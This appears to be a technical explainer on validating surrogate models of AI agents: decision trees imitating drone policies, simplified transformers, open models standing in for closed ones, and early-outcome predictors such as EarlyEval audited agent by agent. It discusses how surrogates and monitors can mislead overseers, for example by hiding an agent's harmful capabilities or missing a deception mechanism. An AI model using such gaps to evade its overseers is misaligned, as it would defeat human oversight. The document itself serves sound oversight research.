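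### What a proof about the tree says of the policy

Imagine that the policy and the tree control identical drones from the same starting position. Until they first choose different actions, the two runs are the same. So if the policy's run ends in a collision, either the tree's run does too or the two disagreed at some step. This gives

policy's risk ≤ tree's risk + chance that the two disagree somewhere in the run.

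The simplest upper limit on the last term is the sum of the disagreement rates at each step. If the tree and the policy disagree on 3% of steps and a run has 50 steps, the sum is 150%, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 100%. If disagreements were independent, the two would agree at every step in about 22% of runs (0.97⁵⁰). The chance of at least one disagreement would then be 78%, still too high to support a safety claim.

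As in the purchasing audit, the surrogate may match every action in more runs than would be expected if its errors were independent. Researchers can measure this whole-run fidelity directly by replaying complete runs and counting those in which every action matches.

Farooq and Iqbal state the summed bound and acknowledge that it is vacuous for their drones. For a single drone, 2.1% disagreement over 200 steps gives a bound of 420%. Five drones make 1,000 decisions in a full-length run, so their trees would disagree with the policy about 21 times.

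The bound would be useful only if the model matched the policy much more closely. To guarantee that the policy's collision risk is below 1% when the model's is 0.3%, the chance of any disagreement in a run must be below 0.7%. With 1,000 decisions in a run, that allows about one disagreement per 143,000 decisions. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this would take about 430,000 held-out decisions with no disagreements, and Farooq and Iqbal tested only 20,000.

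Yet the collision rates of the trees and the policy were almost the same. Farooq and Iqbal attribute this to where the disagreements occur. Only 7% happen within two cells of another drone, while 68% happen where three or more drones are in communication range. But with 21 disagreements per full-length run, 7% is still about 1.5 close to another drone, and hardly any of these can have led to a collision. The tree and the policy may choose different moves that both avoid the other drone. Fidelity gives harmless disagreements the same weight as ones that cause collisions, so it can understate a surrogate's usefulness for one purpose and overstate it for another.

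Whether small errors matter also depends on what happens to them later in the run. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, gives a bound for surrogates of whole groups of agents that makes this precise. Suppose the surrogate adds an error of at most ε at each step, and each step multiplies the error already present by at most *L*. After *T* steps, the total error is at most

ε × (1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*^(*T*−1)).

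With ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, the total error never exceeds 0.05 if *L* is 0.8, because old errors fade. The limit rises to 0.5 if *L* is 1, and to 11.6 if *L* is 1.1. A drone that strays by one cell can still head for the same target, so the error may fade, but a coding agent that misreads a bug early on may build every later edit on the mistake.

### The states on which to measure fidelity

The bound requires the disagreement rate on the states the policy reaches in its own runs. A rate measured on other states can be misleading. Suppose a tree disagrees with the policy in only 4 of the grid's 400 cells. Its fidelity is 99% on cells chosen at random. But if those four cells surround the targets and the policy spends a third of its time there, the tree's fidelity on the states the policy reaches is 67%.

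A tree trained only on the policy's runs has no examples of situations that the policy avoids. If the tree makes a mistake, it may end up in one of these situations, where it is likely to make another. This matters whenever the tree runs by itself, as it does during model checking.

DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, addresses this by repeated correction. Researchers fit a first tree, let it act, and record the situations it reaches. They add those situations to the training data, labeled with the actions the original policy would have taken, and fit a new tree. Zhang and colleagues build their trees this way. VIPER, published in 2018, adapted the method to produce trees for formal verification. It also gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would do the most harm, so that more of the tree's limited number of questions apply to them. Farooq and Iqbal describe a single fit with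 CART, which they chose for its simplicity.

DAgger trains the tree on a mix of states from the policy's runs and states from the tree's own runs. This improves the tree, but the bound requires fidelity measured on the policy's runs, so a score on the mix can't be used in it. A buyer should ask for a separate test on fresh runs of the policy alone.

### Four levels of testing for a surrogate

When agents react to each other, a surrogate's mistakes change what all of them see next. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, designed a sequence of four tests to account for this. Their agents are 17 copies of a language model, each with a position on a circle. At every step, each copy receives a text describing where the others are relative to it and outputs a decision to advance, stay or move back. A run of 100 steps takes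 1,700 calls to the model, so a cheap substitute would save a lot of money.

The agents' behaviour depended on how the text described the positions. Ezaki and colleagues used either six summary numbers or a 24-bin histogram, with bins labelled by their centres in one version and by their edges in another. In the conditions where advancing moved an agent forward, groups run with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, gathered at one point in all 12 runs that used the summary and in none that used a histogram. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, did the reverse at the stronger of two settings. Even putting the same six numbers into a table changed some of GPT-5.4 mini's answers. A surrogate therefore represents a model with a particular input format, and it needs a new test if that format changes.

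Ezaki and colleagues fitted a separate surrogate to GPT's answers under each description, to predict the probabilities of the three actions. A surrogate that failed one level did not go on to the next.

| Level | Question | Summary | Histogram, centres | Histogram, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeatability | Do the fitted responses hold in a second batch of answers to the same inputs? | Passed | Passed | Passed |
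| 2. New inputs | Does the surrogate predict answers to artificial inputs left out of its training? | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| 3. Coverage | Do the training data cover the situations that interacting agents create, with consistent answers? | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| 4. New group runs | Does the surrogate, running by itself, predict new runs of the real agents? | Better after a repair, but not on every measure | Not tested | Not tested |

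The two histogram surrogates failed the third level in different ways. For the version with bin centres, none of the 36 test situations had adequate support in the training data. Often the model moved in the closest training examples but mostly stayed in the test situation. For the version with bin edges, every situation had an exact match in the training data, but in 64% of them the model gave conflicting answers to similar inputs, and only 5% had adequate support. Both surrogates had predicted well enough on held-out artificial inputs to pass the second level, which is where many evaluations stop.

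The summary surrogate had to be revised before its final test. GPT stays put when the other agents form two exactly balanced groups, and the first version of the surrogate applied this pattern too broadly. In a sample of situations from real group runs, it predicted an average 13% chance of staying where GPT always moved, while the revised version predicted 3%. Ezaki and colleagues then made no further changes to the surrogate and compared both versions with 44 new group runs, which took 55,600 calls to GPT. On a scale from 0 to 1, the revised version's average error in how often agents moved was 0.057 lower than the first version's, and its error in how closely they ended up aligned was 0.013 lower. In some conditions, the revised version did worse than the first.

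By this scheme, the drone trees' 97.9% fidelity is a second-level result. The 10,000 runs of the original policy resemble a fourth-level test for six requirements, but they used the same starting conditions as before. To meet the third level, Farooq and Iqbal would have to show that the situations the trees reach on their own resemble those in the training data.

### Better predictions of single steps, worse forecasts of the group

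In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) tested whether the surrogate that best predicts each agent's next step also gives the best forecast for the group. The test used 9,455 published runs in which 32 language-model agents repeatedly revise a yes-or-no opinion after hearing from their neighbours. The surrogates are logistic regressions with different inputs.

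Giving the surrogate the neighbours' current opinions improved its single-step predictions in all 16 combinations of model, question type and test condition. This also improved the average forecast of the group's opinion on new questions. Adding opinions from earlier rounds improved single-step predictions in 15 of the 16 combinations, but Itkin found no clear change in the group forecasts.

In one combination, a Llama model from Meta answering subjective questions, using the neighbours' opinions improved the single-step predictions but worsened the forecast of how many agents would agree with the statement. The single-step error (measured by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes most) fell from 0.183 to 0.145, while the forecast's average error rose from about 21 to 27 percentage points. A surrogate that ignored the other agents had the worst single-step error of the three, 0.224,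 but its group forecast was off by only about 9 points. Itkin chose this case after seeing the results, to illustrate a reversal, and it covers only six questions, so it doesn't show how often reversals happen.

Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network of Generalist and Specialist Large Language Models*, found a milder version of the same split. Their groups of 48 agents judged medical statements over ten rounds. Some groups mixed a general model with specialists, which were Llama models trained further on texts from one field, such as chemistry or mathematics. In the mixed groups, the best surrogate for an individual agent's final belief used the agent's current belief, its neighbours' beliefs, its assigned role and the model behind it. The best surrogate for the level of consensus used only the agent's current belief and the overall share of agents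 holding each view. Its fidelity in the mixed groups was 91.5% to 92.9%, about one to three percentage points higher than that of the more detailed surrogates.

A surrogate's errors about individual agents can cancel out in a group average or all shift it in the same direction, and a single-step score can't be used to tell which will happen. An overseer who cares about a team's collective behavior should therefore choose a surrogate by how accurately it forecasts that behavior.

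### A surrogate that only has to rank

Some uses require much less fidelity. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a surrogate to decide which tests to run on an agent. Its three agents park a car, keep a humanoid robot upright and drive around a track, all in simulation. A tester can simulate only a few of the countless possible starting conditions.

DreamTest uses the agent's training log to learn how the agent acts and how its surroundings respond. Given new starting conditions, it generates several imagined runs and averages their predicted chances of failure. A search procedure uses these averages to propose 50 tests, and the tester runs all 50 on the real agent in the real simulator.

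DreamTest is far from accurate at predicting failures. Xu and colleagues measure its accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average share of alarms that are correct as the threshold falls. A random ranking scores the same as the failure rate, and a perfect one scores 1.

| Task | Failure rate | AUPRC | New failures in 50 tests | Best rival surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
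| Parking | 1.4% | 0.12 | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Humanoid | 6.6% | 0.20 | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| Driving | 12.8% | 0.42 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

The AUPRC figures are for single models, and the counts of new failures are averages for groups of ten models with the best search procedure. The advantage over the best competing method could be due to chance for the humanoid but probably not for the other two tasks. For parking, 50 random tests found an average of 0.5 failures, so even a poor ranking greatly reduced the simulation needed to find failures.

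A false alarm from DreamTest wastes one test but never becomes a claim about the agent, because the simulator checks every proposal. The same check catches errors in the training log, which records the agent before it had finished learning. When Xu and colleagues reran logged parking conditions with the final agent, it succeeded in 71 that had ended in failure during training.

This protection covers only the conditions that the tester runs. Conditions that get low scores from DreamTest go unchecked, and some of them will also make the agent fail. Treating a low score as evidence of safety would require a kind of accuracy that DreamTest works without.

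## Simplified language models that match in training and diverge elsewhere

The drone trees matched their policy on 97.9% of held-out decisions, but those decisions came from the same kind of run as the training data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a match holds when the inputs change. They simplified small language models and compared each with its original on familiar inputs and on inputs that differed in planned ways. The two versions made nearly the same predictions on the familiar inputs but often disagreed on the new ones.

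### Matching brackets

The first task uses sequences in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one, as in "([]){}". There are 20 types of bracket, and the training sequences nest them up to ten deep. The model predicts the next bracket at each position. Friedman and colleagues scored its predictions of closing brackets that come at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets.

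The model is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Its attention mechanism sets how much weight each earlier position gets in the next prediction. The network computes a query for the current position and a key for each earlier one, each a list of 32 numbers, and gives the most weight to the positions whose keys best match the query. The best match is usually the most recent opening bracket that hasn't been closed.

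The researchers simplified this matching step in three ways:

- Dimensionality reduction keeps only the few directions in which the keys and queries vary most across 1,000 training sequences.
- Clustering sorts the keys and queries from those sequences into groups and replaces each new one with the centre of the nearest group.
- One-hot attention gives all the weight to the best match and needs no data.

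The rest of the network stays the same, so these surrogates are much closer to the original than a decision tree would be.

When only the types of bracket were new, a model reduced to four dimensions made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns of opening and closing brackets, the original was still almost perfect, but the reduced model's predictions differed considerably from it. The familiar patterns were also shorter, so the researchers separately tested new patterns of at most 32 brackets. The simplified models made errors there too.

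On another test set, where brackets were nested more deeply than in the training data, the original model's accuracy fell to about 75%. A version reduced to eight dimensions did worse, partly because it failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The reduced models kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, which seems to be enough for familiar sequences. But they lost some of the detail that distinguishes one depth from another.

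One-hot attention agreed closely with the original model on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. In deep sequences, the original model sometimes gives the most attention weight to the right bracket but spreads too much over others, and one-hot attention removes that source of error.

If a surrogate generalises better than the agent, it can mislead an overseer by predicting success where the agent will fail. If it generalises worse, it can make the agent look incapable of things the agent can do, which is dangerous if one of those things is harmful.

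### Code completion

Friedman and colleagues also trained larger models to predict the next character in about 200,000 Java functions, then tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Each model has 16 attention heads, which carry out the matching step separately. The researchers simplified the models by reducing the dimensions of one head at a time. On characters that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified version consistently agreed with it less often in the other languages than in Java.

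The largest effect came from simplifying a head that helps the model copy words from earlier in the function. Agreement on these repeated words fell to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the unfamiliar languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and common Java keywords, so an average over all characters would understate the problem.

The table shows how dimensionality reduction and clustering fared under each planned change. It includes a third task, translating simple instructions into commands. For code, the researchers used only dimensionality reduction.

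| Task | Planned change | Fall in agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets | New patterns | Considerable |
| Brackets | Deeper nesting | Clear |
| Java code | Other programming languages | Clear |
| Java code | Deeper nesting | None visible |
| Instructions | A known verb in new combinations | None visible |
| Instructions | Greater length | Small |

Deeper nesting reduced agreement for bracket sequences but not for Java. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the surrounding text in human-written code also gives clues about which bracket comes next.

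These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found a similar problem in models with up to 8 billion parameters. They studied circuits, which are small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on a task when the rest is switched off. In one task, a prompt lists which object is in which box and asks about one box. A circuit derived from questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object, where 1 means it matches the full model.

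Rai and colleagues tested 136 pairs of task variants in this way. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did.

Building the surrogate from more varied data can help. A circuit derived from a mixture of box questions and additions scored 0.70 on the boxes and 0.92 on the additions, at least as well as circuits derived from each task alone. But this works only for changes the builders anticipated.

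### Two agents that differ only after a change

More data from the familiar setting may not help predict how an agent will behave in a new one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that two agents can behave identically in every situation observed so far and still make opposite choices after the setting changes.

In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Suppose five types of patient are equally common, and two of them naturally have a certain blood pressure. Treatment A works for 40% of all patients and B for 60%. Two agents have correctly learned these figures and how the results vary with blood pressure, and both choose B.

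Now every patient also takes a second drug that sets blood pressure to that level. Three of the five patient types have never had this level before, so the agents' past experience does not show what will happen to these patients. The agents' internal models of the world give different predictions for them.

| What the agent's model predicts | Types who always had this level | Types who have it because of the drug | All patients |
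|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, treatment A | Works for 1 of 2 | Works for 0 of 3 | 20% |
| First agent, treatment B | Works for 2 of 2 | Works for 2 of 3 | 80% |
| Second agent, treatment A | Works for 1 of 2 | Works for 3 of 3 | 80% |
| Second agent, treatment B | Works for 2 of 2 | Works for 0 of 3 | 40% |

The first agent keeps choosing B, and the second switches to A. Watching them treat a million patients without the drug would not have revealed this difference.

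Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* under a change if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. The observer can rule out a decision if it is worse than some alternative in every world model that fits the observations.

Their main theorem says exactly when this is possible for a change that sets a variable to a known value. In the simplest case, where the agent knows nothing else about the patient, let *q* be the share of patients who already had the new blood pressure. Let *s*_A and *s*_B be the shares of all patients who had it *and* recovered under each treatment. The agent's predicted success rate for A after the change must then lie between *s*_A and *s*_A + (1 − *q*), because the remaining patients might all fail or all recover. The same holds for B. The observer can rule out A only if the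 worst case for B beats the best case for A:

*s*_B > *s*_A + (1 − *q*).

In the example, *q* is 0.4, *s*_A is 0.2 and *s*_B is 0.4, so the range is 20% to 80% for A and 40% to 100% for B. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If this blood pressure had occurred naturally in more than two-thirds of patients, with the same success rates among them, the observer could have ruled out A. The agent is easier to predict when the change leads to conditions that were already common.

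Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the ranges, as can knowing that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. Knowing how the change works also helps. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, no amount of past behaviour can rule out any decision. Data on the new patients can help, but may not be enough. If the observer knows that 90% of them will have the blood pressure in question but not why, the worst case for B is 55 percentage points below A, compared with 100 points if the observer knew nothing and 40 points in the original example.

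The theorem assumes that the agent acts on a causal model of the world, that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the original environment, and that the agent always chooses the best action according to that model. It also assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal and has unlimited data. Small errors in the agent's model, or a goal slightly different from the one the observer assumes, widen the ranges. The theory also leaves out feedback, so it doesn't describe a coding agent that acts, reads the result and acts again very well.

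The theorem covers every world model that fits the data, however strange, but real agents may be more regular. It also applies only to an observer who has to predict the agent's choices from its past behaviour. Someone who can run a copy of the agent in a simulation of the new conditions can see which treatment it chooses.

### Agreement on answers, evidence and internal structure

Sometimes the surrogate is another language model. Outsiders can't inspect the internals of a closed model such as GPT-4o, so researchers often study an open one instead and hope the findings carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured how well findings carry over for eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

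Chlenski and colleagues' main benchmark, BoolQ, has 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each about a short passage. For every question, they measured how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other. They then deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt and measured how much this preference changed, to see what the answer depended on. For five open models, they also compared internal signals. Agreement is the squared correlation between two models, which ranges from 0 for no correlation to 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship.

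| What the researchers compared | Median agreement |
|---|---|
| Preference between the answers | 0.72 |
| Change in preference after deleting a sentence | 0.45 |
| Change in preference after deleting a word | 0.17 |
| Average attention to each sentence (open models) | 0.90 |
| Size of the internal change after deleting a sentence (open models) | 0.84 |
| How far that change points towards one answer (open models) | 0.20 |

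The models attended to the same sentences, but their attention barely predicted which sentences mattered. The median agreement between attention in an open model and the effect of deleting sentences in another model was 0.002. An auditor who took similar attention patterns as proof that two models work alike would be misled.

Across all the benchmarks, which also cover logical inference, pronouns and reading comprehension, agreement on predictions was higher than agreement on the effects of deletions in 360 of 385 comparisons. But part of this gap comes from pooling questions with different answers. Two models that are usually right will both favour "true" on one set of questions and "false" on the other, which raises the correlation even if their degrees of confidence are unrelated. Among questions whose answer is "true", median agreement was 0.50 for predictions and 0.43 for deletions,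 compared with 0.41 and 0.43 among those whose answer is "false". Among questions that both models answered correctly, agreement was higher for deletions. So neither kind of agreement is always higher, and a good score on one can't replace a test of the other.

Chlenski and colleagues also looked for prompts on which a surrogate can be trusted. They used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of the passage most influenced GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the prediction was right 82% of the time. Chance would give 29%, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would give 63%. On the other prompts, Qwen's predictions were right 47% of the time. Choosing the prompts on which the surrogate was most confident did not help for any of the twelve model pairs they tried.

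The benchmarks involve choosing from a few fixed answers, so the figures may not carry over to agents. The study also leaves out Claude and GPT-5 because they don't provide the probabilities the method needs.

If auditors find no mechanism for deception in an open model, that is also weak evidence that a closed model lacks one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, points out that two models can produce the same output by different computations.

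### A validation study with planned shifts

A validation study for a simplified model of an agent should start with a list of the changes the overseer expects once the model is in use. Suppose a company has built a failure predictor from its coding agent's runs on short Python tasks. It may soon use the agent for JavaScript, for longer tasks or with access to a database, or it may replace the model behind the agent. The company should test the predictor under each of these changes separately, because an average over all of them could hide a serious failure in one.

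For each change, the testers run the real agent under the new conditions and compare the results with the surrogate's predictions. They also record whether the surrogate's errors on JavaScript, for example, are mostly false alarms, which waste time, or missed failures, which give false reassurance. If the surrogate predicts single actions, the testers also need to measure how closely its predictions match the agent's behavior over a whole run.

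Some differences will be due to chance. Rai and colleagues resampled their test data to estimate how much scores vary by chance, and counted a failure only when the drop was larger than that. Testers need roughly 320 independent cases in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 97% to 92%. Decisions from the same run are not independent, so 320 steps from three runs would not be enough.

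The study should end with a statement of where the overseer may consult the surrogate. The Canadian C-Spine Rule has one, since it covers only alert adults with stable vital signs. For the failure predictor, with invented results, it might read:

> The predictor is suitable for Python tasks of up to 50 steps. It is not suitable for JavaScript, where it missed twice as many failures, or for tasks with database access, where nobody has tested it.

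The last sentence matters most because it makes refusal the default. Without it, people will probably assume that a surrogate with good results on Python also works on whatever they need next.

### Shifts that nobody planned for

No test set can cover every possible change. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for agents themselves. If an imperfect agent's choices depend only on its goal and the current state, then for any failure rate below 100%, some sufficiently long combination of goals will make the agent fail more often than that.

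Their response is to certify small pieces of the agent's knowledge instead. If the agent does well on a set of goals that all depend on one particular step, such as submitting a form, its choices reveal what it expects that step to do. Let δ be the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible policy and *n* the largest number of goals in a sequence. The probability *P̂* inferred from the agent's choices then differs from the true probability *P* by at most

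1 / [2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δ*P*(1 − *P*) / (1 − 2δ).

With δ = 5% and *n* = 20, the error is at most 4 percentage points, but this is guaranteed only for the certified steps. The method also requires the tester to know the true probability, so it suits simulators better than a company's live systems. Still, it shows that a partial guarantee can be useful if people know which steps it covers.

It is harder to notice when a case falls outside the tested conditions. A program can compare each new input with the surrogate's training data and withhold the prediction if it finds nothing similar. This would catch a JavaScript file but not the second drug in the treatment example, because each patient's blood pressure would look familiar. Only the overall pattern would be unusual, because all patients would now have a level that 40% used to have. An overseer therefore has to watch the mix of cases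 as well as each case, and has to hear about changes from the people who introduce them.

It may be possible to adapt the surrogate to the new conditions. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for explainers, tools that break a language model's internal activity into more readable features. In GPT-2 Small, adapting the explainer with about 2,000 unlabelled samples from the new setting raised its score from 0.74 to 0.96, where the score measures how strongly the chosen features affect the output. In the much larger Llama 3.1-8B, a similar score rose only from 0.789 to 0.794. One step of the method, used alone on GPT-2 Small, perfectly aligned the explainer with the new data by a geometric measure but reduced the score to 0.44. An adapted surrogate therefore needs to be tested again on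 the task people will use it for.

Random spot checks can reveal changes that nobody anticipated. Each month, the overseer compares the surrogate's predictions with what the agent did in a random sample of current cases. If 300 cases show no disagreement, the 3/*n* bound puts the disagreement rate for that month's cases below about 1%. If a change causes errors in 1 case in 1,000, a sample of 300 has only about a 26% chance of including one. For rare errors with severe consequences, the overseer needs a safeguard that does not depend on the surrogate, such as requiring a person's approval before the agent deletes data.

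## An outcome predictor applied to agents it was not trained on

A company that switches coding agents would like to keep its failure predictor, because training a new predictor may take hundreds of finished runs. In September 2026, one research group reported good average results for a predictor on agents that were not in its training data. A second paper then tested the same design on each agent separately and found large errors for a few of them.

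### How EarlyEval stops a run

Developers test coding agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and repeat the test after each change. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) put the cost of one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, at $715 to $935 for a leading model. Some of this money pays for steps that no longer affect the result. In one 45-step run, the agent correctly fixed the bug at step 23 with a one-line change, its only edit to the source code, and spent the remaining steps testing.

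EarlyEval stops such runs early and records a predicted outcome in place of the real one. After each step, it calculates up to 517 features of the run so far, including counts of edits and errors, a compressed version of the text and, where the benchmark provides a reference solution, how much the agent's work overlaps with it. Two sets of gradient-boosted trees then score the run, one predicting success and the other failure. If neither set makes a confident prediction, the run continues.

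The raw scores are poor probabilities, so EarlyEval adjusts them by Platt scaling:

*p* = σ(*a* · logit(*s*) + *b*),

where *s* is the raw score, logit(*s*) = ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), and σ turns the result back into a probability. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.97 becomes 0.95. EarlyEval chooses *a* and *b* on runs set aside from the training agents, so nothing guarantees that they suit a new one. It stops a run as soon as either probability reaches a threshold, which was 0.95 on SWE-bench Verified.

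In leave-one-agent-out testing, researchers train a predictor on all agents but one, test it on the remaining agent, and repeat this for every agent. Shi and colleagues tested EarlyEval this way on 7,805 runs by 16 agents. It stopped 35% of the runs early and predicted the outcome correctly in 95% of those. This saved 26% of the steps and about 30% of the tokens. The agents' measured success rates changed by 1.1 percentage points on average, and their ranking hardly changed. A threshold of 0.75 saved 63% of the steps but changed the success rates by 4.1 points.

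Medical researchers do something similar with hospitals or regions. *Development and validation of prediction models to estimate risk*, a British study of hip and knee replacements, tested its models in each of 13 regions. The hip model's AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.74, and the researchers calculated that it should fall between 0.70 and 0.75 in a new but similar setting. A range like this is more useful to someone with a new agent than an average over the agents already tested.

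The 16 agents also shared the same scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, although they used different language models. On TerminalBench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Shi and colleagues tested new models and new scaffolds separately. At a threshold of 0.85, every success prediction had a stated probability of at least 85%, but these predictions were right 82% of the time for agents with a new model and only 69% of the time for agents with a new scaffold. The failure predictions were right about 90% of the time in both cases. Shi and colleagues recommend EarlyEval for quick comparisons during development and full runs for published scores.

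### Checking the agents one at a time

*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) uses 4,989 runs by 10 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The public release of EarlyEval contains code but no trained predictor, so Cao trained one of the same design, without features from the reference solutions. Cao's version stopped 57% of the runs at the 0.95 threshold, compared with 35% for the original, so the two may not make the same errors.

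Cao held out each agent in turn and measured the signed calibration gap, which is the average probability the predictor gave when it stopped a run minus the share of those stops that were correct. A positive gap means the predictor was overconfident. For GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, the predictor declared success in 235 runs with an average probability of about 97%, but only 78% of those runs succeeded, so the gap was 0.186. The 51 false successes would have raised GPT-5 mini's benchmark score by about ten percentage points, minus any points lost to false failures.

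Part of such a gap can have a simple cause. If the training agents succeed more often than the new one, the predictor will tend to expect too much success. Cao corrected for this with the ratio

*r* = [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_train / (1 − π_train)],

where π_new is the new agent's success rate and π_train is the rate in the training data. The correction multiplies the odds of each success prediction by *r* and divides the odds of each failure prediction by *r*. Suppose the training agents succeed 70% of the time and the new agent 50%. Then *r* is 0.43, and a 95% prediction of success, which is odds of 19 to 1, drops to odds of 8.1 to 1, or 89%.

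This correction is exact only if the new agent's successes look like other agents' successes and its failures look like their failures. It also requires the new agent's true success rate, which nobody knows before testing the agent. Cao used the correction to explain the gaps, and it did not change which runs the predictor stopped.

| Agent and prediction | Stops | Gap | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
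| All agents, success | 2,465 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| GPT-5 mini, success | 235 | 0.186 | 0.142 |
| All agents, failure | 357 | 0.106 | 0.042 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, failure | 61 | 0.115 | 0.111 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, failure | 41 | 0.111 | 0.105 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, failure | 25 | 0.958 | Not meaningful |

GPT-5 mini's lower success rate explains only about a quarter of its gap. Correcting for success rates reduces the gap for failure predictions as a whole from 0.106 to 0.042, but that improvement comes from one agent, Gemini 3 Pro. The dataset records every Gemini 3 Pro run as a success, possibly because of a labelling error, so all 25 of its failure stops count as wrong. Leaving out those 25 stops lowers the overall gap to 0.042 without any correction.

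### How an average hides a bad agent

The average gap for success predictions was only 0.019, and about nine-tenths of it came from GPT-5 mini, which accounted for less than a tenth of the stops. The other agents' gaps nearly cancel out, because the predictor was slightly overconfident about some and underconfident about others.

Shi and colleagues avoided this cancellation by averaging the size of each agent's shift and ignoring its direction. But an average shift of 1.1 points could mean that all 16 agents were off by about one point, or that one was off by ten points and the other 15 by half a point. The nearly unchanged ranking makes the second possibility unlikely for their agents.

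Leave-one-agent-out testing also gives each agent a slightly different predictor, so two agents' gaps may differ because their predictors had different training data. To remove this explanation, Cao left out two agents at a time, trained one predictor on the other eight and applied it to both. The median difference between the two agents' corrected gaps was 0.018 for success predictions, across all 45 pairs, and 0.039 for failure predictions, across the 35 pairs with enough stops. Cao had decided in advance that a median below 0.05 would not count as a broad difference between agents, so the audit does not support such a difference. It also does not rule one out for failure predictions, because their 95% interval extends to 0.064.

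A median over pairs is also a poor way to find one or two bad agents. One agent belongs to only nine of the 45 pairs, and two agents together belong to 17, which is still less than half. Cao therefore also examined each of the 20 combinations of agent and prediction separately. Two kept a large gap whichever other agent Cao left out:

- GPT-5 mini's success predictions had a median corrected gap of 0.138 and were overconfident in all nine pairings.
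- Claude Opus 4.6's failure predictions had a median corrected gap of 0.111 and were overconfident in all eight pairings with enough stops.

Both gaps also appeared in each half of the tasks. Raising the threshold would not have fixed the overconfidence for GPT-5 mini, where the gap grew from 0.113 at a threshold of 0.90 to 0.170 at 0.975.

The nine pairings reuse the same runs of GPT-5 mini and mostly the same training agents, so they are not independent tests. Chance is still an implausible explanation for that gap, because 51 of the 235 stops were wrong and the corrected probabilities imply about 18. The evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 is weaker. About six of 41 stops were wrong where the corrected probabilities imply about two, and one result like that could turn up by chance in a search through 20 combinations.

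Cao then looked for the same two errors on TerminalBench, in 15,889 runs by 29 models that shared a scaffold. The predictor never declared success in a GPT-5 mini run, so that gap could not be measured. It declared failure in 45 Claude Opus 4.6 runs, with a corrected gap of 0.062 (95% interval −0.109 to 0.256). That result is compatible with no error and with one twice as large as on SWE-bench Verified. TerminalBench therefore neither replicated nor refuted the pattern. Among the 27 models with enough failure stops, the median size of the gap was only 0.010.

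### How the mix of tasks changes the AUROC

A predictor can have a high AUROC because it separates hard tasks from easy ones, even if it cannot distinguish a good run from a bad one on the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two bugs from SWE-bench Verified. An agent tried to fix each bug ten times, and failed nine times on the hard one and once on the easy one. A predictor that gave every attempt at the hard bug a 90% risk of failure and every attempt at the easy bug a 10% risk would have a high AUROC, even though it ignored what happened in each run.

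Ten of the 20 runs failed and ten succeeded, which makes 100 pairs of one failure and one success. For the AUROC, a correctly ranked pair counts as 1 and a tie as a half.

| Pair | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on the hard task, success on the easy one | 9 × 9 = 81 | Correct |
| Both runs on the same task | 9 + 9 = 18 | Tied |
| Failure on the easy task, success on the hard one | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong |

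The pooled AUROC, calculated over all runs together, is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within each task it is 0.5, because the predictor gives all ten attempts the same score. The predictor would help a developer decide which task to give to a stronger agent, but not which run to stop.

If a new agent fails 60% of its attempts at the hard task and 40% at the easy one, the unchanged predictor's AUROC drops to 0.60 because the case mix is different. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* points out that in medicine, a model's weights may also be wrong for the new patients, so a fall in AUROC does not by itself show whether the case mix or the weights are responsible.

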